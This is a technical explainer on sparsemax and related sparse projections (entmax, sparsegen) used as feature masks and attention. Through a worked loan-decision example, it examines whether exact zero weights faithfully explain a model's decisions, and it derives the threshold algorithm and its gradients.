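# Sparsemax, Sparse Feature Masks and Whether They Faithfully Explain a Model's Decisions

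## What a feature mask is and what would make it a faithful explanation

A feature mask is a vector of weights, one per input feature, that a neural network multiplies by its inputs when making a prediction. A weight of zero removes the feature at that point in the network. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced sparsemax, a function that produces such weights, often with many exact zeros. Developers present these masks as explanations of what a model did. *Prediction of bank transaction fraud using TabNet an adaptive deep learning architecture* (2026) recommends a mask-based network partly because banks must justify flagged transactions in disputes and audits.

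Suppose a bank's model assesses loan applications using income, age and postcode. It recommends denying an application, and the bank shows the applicant a mask with 0.7 on income, 0.3 on age and 0 on postcode. She had suspected that the bank avoids her district, but the zero seems to show that her postcode played no part. She might also infer that income counted for more than twice as much as age, or that a higher salary would have got her the loan. Such inferences matter legally in the United States, where a creditor who turns someone down must state the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets the rule to mean that those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". Whether the mask supports any of her conclusions depends on what the network does before and after multiplying by the mask.

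### From scores to weights

The network first computes a score vector, with one unnormalised number per feature. Suppose the applicant's scores are 1.2 for income, 0.8 for age and −0.5 for postcode. These scores must be converted into weights that are non-negative and sum to one. The set of all such weight vectors is the probability simplex. With three features, it is a triangle. At each corner, one feature has all the weight, and at every point on an edge, at least one feature has zero weight.

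Softmax, the standard map from scores to the simplex, takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_i(z) = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

For the applicant, softmax gives weights of about 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10. Because an exponential is always positive, softmax never reaches an edge of the triangle, where a weight would be zero, so postcode keeps a tenth of the weight even if it is irrelevant. Sparsemax returns the point of the simplex nearest to the score vector, which here is (0.7, 0.3, 0). The entries with non-zero weight, income and age, are called the support.

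A model with a feature mask has a selector, which computes the mask, and a predictor, which turns the masked features into a decision. In TabNet (Arık and Pfister, 2021), Google's network for tabular data, the two are parts of one network and train together. TabNet works in several steps, each with its own mask. In an example where the task is to predict a person's income from census data, one step selects features related to occupation and another selects features related to investments.

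Attention weights are written the same way as a feature mask, but they multiply encoded vectors rather than input features. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes a translation system that encodes each source word as a vector and averages those vectors with softmax weights for every word it writes. To translate "the man" as "l'homme", the system has to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'", and its weights for "l'" fell on both English words. Bahdanau and colleagues read the weights as showing which source positions mattered. They also noted that each vector contains information about the whole sentence, with a focus on its own word and the words near it.

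That second remark makes a zero hard to interpret. A sentiment classifier that receives "not very good" might put 0.7 on the vector for "good", 0.3 on "very" and nothing on "not". But the encoder may already have mixed the negation into the vector for "good", so the zero doesn't necessarily remove the influence of "not". Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, made this their central objection to treating sparse attention as an explanation. A mask over raw features, like the bank's, avoids this problem but has others.

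### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones, and most later work relies on this distinction. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A loan officer who sees income and age in the mask will probably find it convincing, but this is evidence only of plausibility. A mask with a weight of 0.9 on postcode would alarm the same officer, yet it might be faithful.

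Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to be the worst case. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an account of the model's reasons, and accepts that account without question. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from usefulness. For example, a system could highlight random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights would misdescribe the model every time. Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore cannot test its faithfulness, because people who need the explanation don't already know how the model works.

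Researchers had mostly treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and then refuted one method after another by counter-example. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive because an explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will not match the model's behavior on some inputs. They proposed judging faithfulness by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for some models or tasks, or in some regions of the input space, but not in others. On that view, the bank's masks could explain decisions well for applicants from some districts and poorly for the rest.

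Recent papers still treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this view directly, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formalises it by defining relevance scores as faithful if they predict, to within a stated tolerance, the effects of a stated family of interventions that the model encountered or was regularised for in training. But there is no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open validation problem, since the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

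Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give a reason for the disagreement that seems right. An explanation can be judged accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of highlighted inputs does not. The list could mean that the prediction depends on those inputs, or that those inputs are enough to produce it, and Shanklin and colleagues show that standard measures of these two properties can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, had already listed six claims that a reader might reasonably attach to highlighted text, from "this text supports the decision" to "this text includes all the information that informed the decision".

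### Four claims a mask might support

For masks, four claims matter most:

- **No influence:** the features with zero weight had no effect on the prediction.
- **Sufficiency:** the features in the support are enough to produce the prediction.
- **Necessity:** without the features in the support, the model would not have made the prediction.
- **Ranking:** a larger weight means a more important feature.

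*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency and necessity exactly. A set $S$ of features is $\epsilon$-sufficient if the model's average output is within $\epsilon$ of the original output when $S$ keeps its values and the remaining features take values from a reference distribution. $S$ is $\epsilon$-necessary if the average output is within $\epsilon$ of the baseline when $S$ takes reference values and the other features keep their own. The baseline is the output when every feature comes from the reference distribution, and both properties depend on that distribution. A looser test of necessity, which is enough for a loan decision, is whether the decision flips when $S$ takes reference values.

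A more detailed version of the loan model shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. The reference is a single benchmark customer whom the bank approved. The model receives income and age as distances below that customer's values, so 0 means "at the benchmark", and the applicant is one unit below the benchmark on each. The predictor multiplies the masked income gap by 1 and the masked age gap by 5, adds the results to get a risk figure, and denies the loan if the risk exceeds 1.2. The selector sets the mask from the postcode alone. Southern and central postcodes produce the mask the applicant saw, while northern ones put all the weight on income. The applicant lives in the south and the benchmark customer lives in the centre.

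| Application | Mask (income, age, postcode) | Risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| As filed | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.7 + 1.5 = 2.2 | Denial |
| Northern postcode | 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | Approval |
| Postcode at benchmark | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 2.2 | Denial |
| Income at benchmark | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 1.5 | Denial |
| Age at benchmark | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.7 | Approval |
| Income and age at benchmark | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0 | Approval |

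The claim that postcode has no influence is false. If the applicant had a northern address and nothing else changed, she would get her loan. Yet the weight on postcode is zero for both addresses, and changing only the postcode while holding the mask fixed would not change the risk, because the mask multiplies postcode by zero. Postcode therefore has no direct effect, which is the effect with the mask held fixed, but its total effect, with the mask recomputed, is large enough to reverse the decision. Arık and Pfister write that a feature with zero weight "should have no contribution to the decision", which is true only of the direct effect in the loan model.

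Jacovi and Goldberg describe the same thing happening with words. A reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is short. The selector has learned a correlation between "Iran" and negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative and passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor never receives "Iran", but replacing it with "Hawaii" in the review would turn the prediction positive.

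The loan explanation is sufficient, because the risk stays at 2.2 when income and age are kept as filed and postcode is set to the benchmark. Income and age therefore form a rationale in the usual sense. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) defines a rationale as an extract of the input that is short enough for a person to understand and that leads the model to the same prediction as the whole input. By that definition, the bank has given the applicant a good rationale, but it has left out the reason she most wanted to check.

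Income and age together are also necessary, since moving both to the benchmark removes the denial. This depends on the particular model and doesn't follow from sufficiency. Suppose the selector moved all the weight to postcode whenever income and age indicated no risk, and a southern postcode then contributed a risk of 2. The original mask would be unchanged, and income and age would still be sufficient for the denial. But moving both to the benchmark would no longer remove the denial, because the postcode would then cause it. A sufficient set can be unnecessary if the features outside it carry enough information.

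The ranking claim is the least accurate. Income has the larger weight, but age contributes 1.5 to the risk and income only 0.7. Raising income to the benchmark leaves the denial in place, and the income gap alone would not have caused a denial. The age gap alone would have caused one, and removing it reverses the outcome. Arık and Pfister say that a TabNet weight would correspond to the feature's importance if the function after the mask were linear, which it is not in TabNet. But linearity alone is not enough, since the loan predictor is linear and the ranking still fails because the predictor's coefficients differ (1 and 5).

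There may also be no single correct ranking for the weights to match. Shanklin and colleagues give another credit example, using a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to state in a denial. The procedure uses Shapley values, which divide the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score among the contributing factors. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination, while a past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 independently. The procedure credits the first two factors with 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would have lowered the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. An applicant with a mistake in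 her credit-use record would have no reason to look for it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has a flaw too. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion using a deliberately trivial model, for which Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets give different explanations, each correct by its own standard.

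### Why exact zeros looked promising

Sparse masks were appealing partly because they are brief. Meister and colleagues describe the motive behind sparse attention as the hope of tracing a decision to a limited number of items. People can use only so many reasons, and the CFPB advises creditors that giving an applicant more than four is unlikely to help. *InterpreTabNet* (2024) pushes TabNet's masks to be sparser still, on the grounds that masks highlighting several features at once are harder to interpret.

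Softmax weights can also produce a short list, but someone has to choose how many features to report. With weights of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10, the bank would list postcode if it reported three features but not if it reported two, although the network used postcode either way. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, point out that reporting the top few softmax weights amounts to filtering them afterwards. With sparsemax, the list is the support, and every feature outside it had a weight of exactly zero in the network's computation.

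The strongest argument for masks concerned faithfulness. Many explanation methods run after the model has finished, by testing it with altered inputs or fitting a simpler model to its behaviour, and nothing ensures that their output reflects the original computation. A mask, however, is a step in that computation. Treviso and Martins argue that building the explainer into the classifier "naturally favors faithfulness", because the mechanism that explains the decision can also influence it. Jacovi and Goldberg would not accept this from the design alone. They hold that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same testing as any other explanation. The loan model supports their view, since its mask is used in every decision and is still misleading about the postcode.

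Work on exact zeros continues, but with more modest claims. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) prunes the attention patterns of already trained language models and finds that this produces much simpler internal circuits. It recommends using these circuits to identify which words and components contribute to a prediction, but cautions against treating them as complete explanations of the model's behaviour.

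## How sparsemax turns scores into weights with exact zeros

Martins and Astudillo define sparsemax as the nearest point of the probability simplex to a vector $z$ of $K$ scores:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z) = \underset{p \in \Delta}{\arg\min}\ \lVert p - z \rVert^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the simplex and the distance is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) one. Mathematicians call this operation a projection, and they could compute it long before anyone put it inside a neural network. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, trace the usual method to work from 1974. Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2008), in *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions*, needed the projection to fit models with few non-zero coefficients, and remarked that researchers had rediscovered the idea several times. Martins and Astudillo's step was to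 use the projection as a layer in place of softmax, and to work out the derivatives that let a network train through it.

Suppose the bank's loan model now has a fourth feature, existing debt. For one applicant, the scores are 1.2 for income, 0.9 for age, 0.3 for debt and −0.5 for postcode.

### Deriving the threshold

The projection minimises a distance under two constraints: the weights must sum to one, and none may be negative. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here $\tau$ for the sum and $\mu_i \ge 0$ for the sign of each weight. Using half the squared distance, which has the same minimum, the solution must satisfy

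$$p_i - z_i - \mu_i + \tau = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mu_i\, p_i = 0$$

By the second equation, $\mu_i$ and $p_i$ cannot both be non-zero. If a weight is positive, its multiplier is therefore zero, and the first equation gives $p_i = z_i - \tau$. If a weight is zero, the first equation gives $\mu_i = \tau - z_i$, and because $\mu_i$ cannot be negative, the score must be at or below $\tau$. One formula covers both cases:

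$$p_i = \max(0,\ z_i - \tau)$$

Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces any negative result with zero. Only one value of $\tau$ makes the weights sum to one. *Approximate Convex Optimization by Online Game Playing* proves this using the fact that the sum of the weights falls continuously from arbitrarily large values to zero as $\tau$ rises, so it equals one exactly once.

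Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *Projection onto the probability simplex*, picture the scores as points on a number line that all slide left by the same amount until the ones still to the right of zero add up to one. Sliding keeps the gaps between the scores, so two features in the support differ in weight by exactly as much as they differ in score. For example, the applicant's income and age scores differ by 0.3, so their weights also differ by 0.3.

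### The algorithm, line by line

If the support were known, finding the threshold would be easy. The weights in the support $S$ must satisfy $\sum_{j \in S}(z_j - \tau) = 1$, which gives

$$\tau = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} z_j - 1}{|S|}$$

The support always consists of the $k$ highest scores for some $k$, because a feature above the threshold cannot have a higher-scoring feature below it. That leaves only $K$ candidates, and the algorithm picks the right one as follows:

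1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, writing $z_{(1)}$ for the highest.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $1 + k\,z_{(k)} > \sum_{j \le k} z_{(j)}$.
3. Set $\tau$ to the sum of the top $k$ scores, minus one, divided by $k$.
4. Return $\max(0, z_i - \tau)$ for each entry, in the original order.

The test in line 2 looks arbitrary, but a rearrangement that Duchi and colleagues use makes it readable:

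$$\sum_{j \le k} \left(z_{(j)} - z_{(k)}\right) < 1$$

A feature's shortfall is the sum of the gaps between its score and every higher score. The feature belongs to the support if its shortfall is less than one. When features are sorted from highest score to lowest, the shortfall never shrinks down the list, because no existing gap narrows and new gaps are added. The test therefore passes for the first few features and fails for all the rest.

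Income has no shortfall and age has a shortfall of 0.3, so both pass. Debt is 0.9 behind income and 0.6 behind age, so its shortfall is 1.5 and it fails. Postcode fails by much more. Two features pass, so $k = 2$ and the threshold is (1.2 + 0.9 − 1)/2 = 0.55. Subtracting the threshold from each score and setting negative results to zero gives weights of 0.65 for income, 0.35 for age and zero for the other two.

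| Feature | Score | Shortfall | Softmax | Sparsemax | Sparsemax, scores halved | Sparsemax, scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.2 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Age | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Debt | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Postcode | −0.5 | 3.9 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sorting takes time proportional to $K \log K$. Duchi and colleagues avoid the full sort by picking a score at random, testing whether it belongs to the support, and discarding the scores whose membership the test determines. Their method takes expected time proportional to $K$.

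Martins and Astudillo worried in 2016 that sorting would be poorly suited to graphics processors (GPUs), but the problem has proved manageable. In *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention* (2017), Niculae and Blondel moved the projection to the CPU and still translated text at about three quarters of the softmax speed or better. *AdaSplash* (2025) introduced GPU code for attention with entmax, a family of functions that includes softmax and sparsemax. The code searches for the threshold by successive refinement. *AdaSplash-2* (2026) speeds up training further but leaves fully optimised code for running a trained model to future work.

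### What a zero depends on

The last two columns of the table show the same applicant with every score multiplied by a constant. Halving the scores also halves debt's shortfall, to 0.75, so debt passes the test and gets a weight of 0.08. Doubling the scores moves weight from age to income but doesn't change the support. The shortfalls also determine what happens at other multipliers. If the multiplier is below 1/3.9, or about 0.26, all four features have some weight, including postcode. If it is at least 1/0.3, or about 3.3, income has all the weight. The order of the features is the same throughout.

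Dong and Arık (2023), in *SLM*, prove a general formula of this kind and use it to choose how many features a mask keeps. Most models do not adjust the multiplier. Niculae and Blondel include a temperature that divides the scores, with lower temperatures giving more zeros, but they follow earlier work and set it to 1 in their experiments. Training then sets the scale through the size of the parameters that produce the scores. Martins and Astudillo also adjusted the scale after training when they used sparsemax to predict which of several labels applied to an example. They multiplied the scores by a tuned constant because sparser outputs worked better. Changing the scale can therefore add or remove zeros without changing how a model ranks its inputs.

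Whether a feature gets a weight of zero also depends on the other features' scores. If the applicant's income score were 0.6 rather than 1.2, debt's shortfall would drop to 0.9, and debt would enter the mask with a weight of about 0.03, even though her debt and its score would be unchanged. So a weight of zero doesn't mean that the selector scored a feature as irrelevant. Debt's actual score is positive and higher than postcode's, but sparsemax gives both a weight of zero.

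Dong and Arık report a real case that may be of this sort. They trained a single mask for a model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, and listed the ten features with the largest weights. The number of full bathrooms came second, but the number of bedrooms above ground was not on the list. Their explanation is that houses with more bedrooms tend to have more bathrooms, so one of the two was enough for the mask. This guess is sensible but untested, and anyone who concluded from the mask that bedrooms are unrelated to price would probably be wrong.

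### Why the nearest point is so often on an edge

The possible masks for three features form a triangle in the plane of points whose coordinates sum to one. Sparsemax can project the scores onto this triangle in two steps. The first changes every score by the same amount, which moves the score vector straight onto the plane. If the resulting point is outside the triangle, the second step moves it to the nearest point of the triangle. The first applicant's scores of 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5 land on the plane at about (1.03, 0.63, −0.67). Because the third coordinate is negative, this point is outside the triangle, beyond the edge between income and age. The nearest point on that edge is the mask she saw, (0.7, 0.3, 0).

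Only points inside the triangle keep all three weights positive. Points in an endless strip of the plane project onto each edge, and points in an endless wedge project onto each corner. The triangle is small, with sides of about 1.4, so scores that are at all spread out tend to land outside it. Far from the triangle, nearly all points project onto the corners, so multiplying the scores by a large enough number leaves a single feature with all the weight. The same holds in higher dimensions, where the boundary consists of faces on which one or more weights are zero.

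Apart from the zeros, softmax and sparsemax behave similarly. Martins and Astudillo prove that both give equal weights to equal scores, preserve the order of the scores, and ignore a constant added to every score. Reordering the features reorders the weights in the same way. If one score is higher than the rest, multiplying all the scores by a large enough number makes sparsemax give that score all the weight, while softmax only gets closer to doing so as the multiplier grows.

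With two features, the weights depend only on the difference $t$, the first score minus the second. Softmax gives the first feature a weight of $1/(1+e^{-t})$, which is the S-shaped logistic curve. Sparsemax gives it $(t+1)/2$ when $t$ is between −1 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it. The graph is a straight line with flat ends, known as a hard sigmoid. At $t = 1$, sparsemax already gives the second feature a weight of exactly zero, while softmax still gives it 0.27.

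### Gradients through the mask

A network learns by computing how the loss, its measure of error, would change with each parameter. For the selector, this requires the derivative of every weight with respect to every score, a table known as the Jacobian. Inside the support $p_i = z_i - \tau$, and raising any one of the scores in the support by a small amount raises $\tau$ by $1/|S|$ of that amount. Scores outside the support don't appear in the formula for $\tau$ at all. Therefore

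$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} \delta_{ij} - \dfrac{1}{|S|} & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are both in } S \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 if not. For the applicant with four features, raising the income score by 0.1 raises income's weight by 0.05 and lowers age's by 0.05. Raising the debt score from 0.3 to 0.4 does nothing to the mask. Under softmax, the same change to debt would shift all four weights.

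Training needs only the product of this table with the vector $v$ of derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Martins and Astudillo show that each entry of the product in the support is $v_i$ minus the average of $v$ over the support, and every other entry is zero. The amount of computation depends on the size of the support, not on the number of features, which is an advantage over softmax when there are many features. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) uses the same expression for a more recent network.

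The zeros in that product discard information. Suppose the derivatives of the loss with respect to the four weights are 0.4, 0.2, −5 and 0. The −5 means even a small weight on debt would reduce the loss sharply. But the average over income and age is 0.3, so the gradients for the scores are 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0, and training does not push the selector to raise the debt score. If only one feature is in the support, $1 - 1/|S|$ is zero too, so the gradient is zero for every score.

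Sparsemax's gradient depends only on which weights are nonzero, not on their sizes. Peters and colleagues note that the Jacobian is therefore identical for masks of (0.99, 0.01, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). They suggest that other members of the entmax family, whose gradients depend on the sizes of the weights, may give a network more informative signals.

### How features drop out during training

Dong and Arık found that the missing gradient can leave a mask with far fewer features than its designer wants. Their mask is the same for every example, and the model learns its scores directly as free parameters. In a test with 1,000 examples and 100 features, ordinary sparsemax cut the mask to well below 10 features within 15 passes through the data. When they rescaled the scores at every step to keep 30 features, the mask stayed at 30.

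The Jacobian explains why features that leave the support do not return, at least for a mask of this type trained by plain gradient descent. The gradients on the scores in the support always sum to zero, so a training step leaves the total of those scores unchanged. The threshold also stays the same, unless the step pushes one of the scores down to it or below. In that case the feature drops out, and the threshold for the remaining ones is at least as high as before. Since the scores outside the support do not change and the threshold never falls, the support can shrink but not grow. Rescaling can return a feature to the support because it changes the distances between the scores.

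Selectors that compute new scores for each input, as in TabNet or in attention, should be less vulnerable. Debt may be outside the support for one applicant but inside it for another, and the second applicant's gradient updates parameters that also produce debt's score for the first. However, if debt falls outside the support for every applicant early in training, its score can recover only as a side effect of other parameter updates. A zero in the finished model might then be due to chance early in training, even if the feature would have been useful.

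### What gradients miss as a measure of importance

Some explanation methods rank inputs by the gradient of the model's output with respect to each one. In a model with a sparsemax mask, the ranking depends on whether the gradient includes the path through the selector, because a feature with zero weight can still affect the output through that path.

For example, suppose the selector adds a numerical code for the postcode to the age score. As before, the predictor calculates risk by adding the income weight to five times the age weight, which gives 0.65 + 1.75 = 2.4 for this applicant. Increasing the code by 0.1 raises the age score to 1.0 and changes the mask to (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), so the risk rises to 2.6. The gradient of the risk with respect to the postcode is therefore 2, although the postcode has no weight and its own score receives no gradient. This gradient, computed through the whole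 model, captures an influence that the mask doesn't show. If the mask were held fixed, the gradient would be zero, because it would measure only the postcode's direct effect.

Gradients are also limited, because they describe only very small changes. As the debt score rises from 0.3 to 0.55, the mask doesn't change, so the gradient through that score is zero. Beyond 0.55, debt enters the support, and its weight grows by two thirds of any further increase in the score. A method that used only the gradient for this applicant would miss the effect of a moderately larger change in her debt.

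At 0.55 the derivative jumps from 0 to 2/3, so the graph of the weight has a kink. The Jacobian is undefined at such points, where the support is about to change. This hardly matters for training, because scores almost never fall exactly on a kink, and if they do, Martins and Astudillo allow the software to use the derivative from either side or a mixture of the two. The kink matters more for explanations. Two applicants with debt scores of 0.54 and 0.56 have almost the same mask, since the weights change continuously, but a gradient method could show the debt score mattering for only one of them.

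### The 2016 attention experiment

Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax as an attention function on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. They used Stanford's SNLI collection of 570,000 English sentence pairs written and labelled by people. Their network processed each sentence one word at a time, updating a running state. It then scored the state at each premise word against the final state of the hypothesis, turned the scores into weights, and used them to average the premise states.

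They compared four versions of the network. One had no attention, one weighted each word independently with a logistic function, one used softmax, and one used sparsemax.

| Attention | Development accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.84 | 80.99 |
| Independent logistic weights | 82.11 | 80.84 |
| Softmax | 82.86 | 82.08 |
| Sparsemax | 82.52 | 82.20 |

Sparsemax was 0.12 points ahead of softmax on the test set and 0.34 points behind on the development set, so neither was clearly better. When Niculae and Blondel repeated the comparison a year later with a variant of the same network, accuracy was 81.66% with softmax and 82.39% with sparsemax. The softmax result differed by 0.42 points between the two papers, more than three times the original gap on the test set. These results suggest that, on this task, exact zeros do not reduce accuracy. Martins and Astudillo also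 derived a sparsemax loss for classifiers whose output probabilities come from sparsemax, because the usual logarithmic loss is infinite when the correct label has probability zero.

The evidence that the masks explained anything was much weaker. Martins and Astudillo printed four sentence pairs that the network had classified correctly and marked the premise words with non-zero weights. For a premise about a boy on a camel and the hypothesis that a boy is riding an animal, the marked words were "rides on" and "camel". Martins and Astudillo called the selected words "key to making the final decision" but did not remove or replace any words to test this, so the examples are evidence only that the selections are plausible.

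The network's design gives a specific reason for doubt. In another of the four pairs, the premise describes two black dogs frolicking together on the grass, and the hypothesis has two dogs swimming in a lake. The words "frolicking", "grass" and "together" have weight, and "dogs" has none. But the state at "frolicking" may already include information about "dogs", as with the negation in "not very good". The network also starts reading the hypothesis from the final state of the premise, and the last hypothesis state goes straight into the decision, so information about the premise can reach the answer without going through attention. The version with no attention, which used only the last state of each sentence, was still right on 80.99% of the test pairs.

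## Other projections and how they control the number of zeros

Sparsemax is one of many functions that turn scores into weights, and most of them share a form that Niculae and Blondel set out in 2017. Suppose a selector looked only for the weights with the highest average score. It would give all the weight to the top feature. Small changes to the scores would hardly ever alter that choice, so the gradient would be zero almost everywhere and the network could not learn from it. Niculae and Blondel therefore subtract a second term, a regulariser $\Omega$, which penalises concentrated weights:

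$$\underset{p \in \Delta}{\arg\max}\ \ p \cdot z - \gamma\,\Omega(p)$$

Here $p \cdot z$ is the average of the scores weighted by $p$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\Omega$ is negative Shannon entropy, $\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, the solution is softmax. If it is half the squared norm, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert p \rVert^2$, the solution is sparsemax. The squared distance in the definition of sparsemax expands to $\lVert p \rVert^2 - 2\,p \cdot z + \lVert z \rVert^2$. The last term does not depend on $p$, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising $p \cdot z - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert p \rVert^2$.

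The loan applicant's scores were 1.2 for income, 0.9 for age, 0.3 for debt and −0.5 for postcode. Putting all the weight on income gives an average score of 1.2, which falls to 0.70 after subtracting a penalty of 0.5. Equal weights give an average of 0.475 and a penalty of 0.125, which leaves 0.35. The sparsemax mask of (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0) reaches 0.82, and no other mask does better.

Whether a regulariser produces zeros depends on its slope where a feature's weight is zero. Shannon entropy has an infinite slope there, so giving the feature a tiny weight always improves the objective, however low its score. The squared norm has a finite slope there, so a feature with a low enough score gets a weight of exactly zero.

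### Between softmax and sparsemax

Peters and colleagues built the entmax family on a set of entropies that the physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed in 1988:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha - 1)} \sum_i \left(p_i - p_i^{\alpha}\right)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes Shannon entropy. At $\alpha = 2$ it equals the sparsemax regulariser with its sign reversed, apart from a constant. Maximising $p \cdot z + H_\alpha(p)$ gives

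$$p_i = \max\bigl(0,\ (\alpha - 1) z_i - \tau\bigr)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

where $\tau$ is again the one threshold that makes the weights sum to one. The formula differs from sparsemax in two ways: it shrinks or stretches the scores before subtracting the threshold, and it raises the result to a power. For the applicant, different values of $\alpha$ give these masks:

| $\alpha$ | Income | Age | Debt | Postcode |
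|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (softmax) | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 1.25 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2 (sparsemax) | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Postcode drops out at an $\alpha$ of about 1.45, debt at about 1.77 and age at about 4.33. The figure for age follows from a general rule that the top feature takes all the weight once it leads the next one by at least $1/(\alpha - 1)$. Moving a little weight from the top feature to the runner-up lowers the weighted score by the gap between their scores per unit of weight, and raises the entropy term by at most $1/(\alpha - 1)$ per unit. The lead has to be at least 1 for sparsemax and 2 for 1.5-entmax, while no lead is large enough for softmax.

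Intermediate values of $\alpha$ also reduce sparsemax's training problem. In the earlier example, sparsemax sent no gradient to the debt score, even though giving debt a little weight would have sharply reduced the loss. Under 1.5-entmax with the same derivatives, debt is in the support and its score receives a gradient of about −1.3, so training raises it. Postcode still receives no gradient because it is outside the support, and Peters and colleagues prove that this holds for any such feature when $\alpha$ is above 1.

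### Finding the threshold

For $\alpha = 1.5$ the weights are squares, so requiring them to sum to one gives a quadratic equation in $\tau$, which Peters and colleagues solve exactly. They halve the scores and sort them. For each $k$ they take the mean $M$ of the top $k$ halved scores and the sum $S$ of squared deviations from that mean, and compute

$$\tau = M - \sqrt{\frac{1 - S}{k}}$$

They stop when $\tau$ lies between the $k$-th halved score and the next one. The applicant's top three halved scores are 0.6, 0.45 and 0.15, which give $M = 0.4$ and $S = 0.105$, so the threshold is about −0.146, between debt's 0.15 and postcode's −0.25. Subtracting the threshold from these three scores and squaring the results gives the mask in the table.

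Other values of $\alpha$ may have no exact formula, but bisection works for all of them. At a threshold of $(\alpha - 1) z_{\max} - 1$, the top feature has a weight of 1, so the weights sum to at least 1. At $(\alpha - 1) z_{\max} - K^{1 - \alpha}$, each of the $K$ features has a weight of at most $1/K$, so they sum to at most 1. The true threshold lies between these two values. The algorithm tries the midpoint, checks whether the weights sum to more or less than 1, and keeps the half that contains the true threshold. For the applicant with $\alpha = 1.5$, the search starts between −0.4 and 0.1. The weights sum to 1.01 at the midpoint of −0.15, so the threshold must be slightly higher.

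Recent work has mostly cut the number of steps. *AdaSplash* uses the slope and curvature of the total weight to jump closer to the answer, and returns to bisection if a jump leaves the bracket. In a test with $\alpha = 1.5$, it needed 3 steps, compared with 23 for plain bisection.

*AdaSplash-2* starts from a better first guess at the threshold. It rounds each score down to one of a few levels, eight by default, and solves the smaller problem that results. Rounding down can only lower the estimated threshold, and by less than the width of one level, so the first guess may keep a feature outside the support but never drops one inside it. One or two further passes then typically find the exact threshold. Rounding up instead could turn a small nonzero weight into a zero, which could mislead anyone who stopped early and treated the zeros as claims about the model.

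### Setting sparsity directly

Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, wanted a dial for the number of zeros. Their function, sparsegen, subtracts a multiple of the squared norm from the sparsemax objective:

$$\underset{p \in \Delta}{\arg\min}\ \ \lVert p - z \rVert^2 - \lambda \lVert p \rVert^2, \qquad \lambda < 1$$

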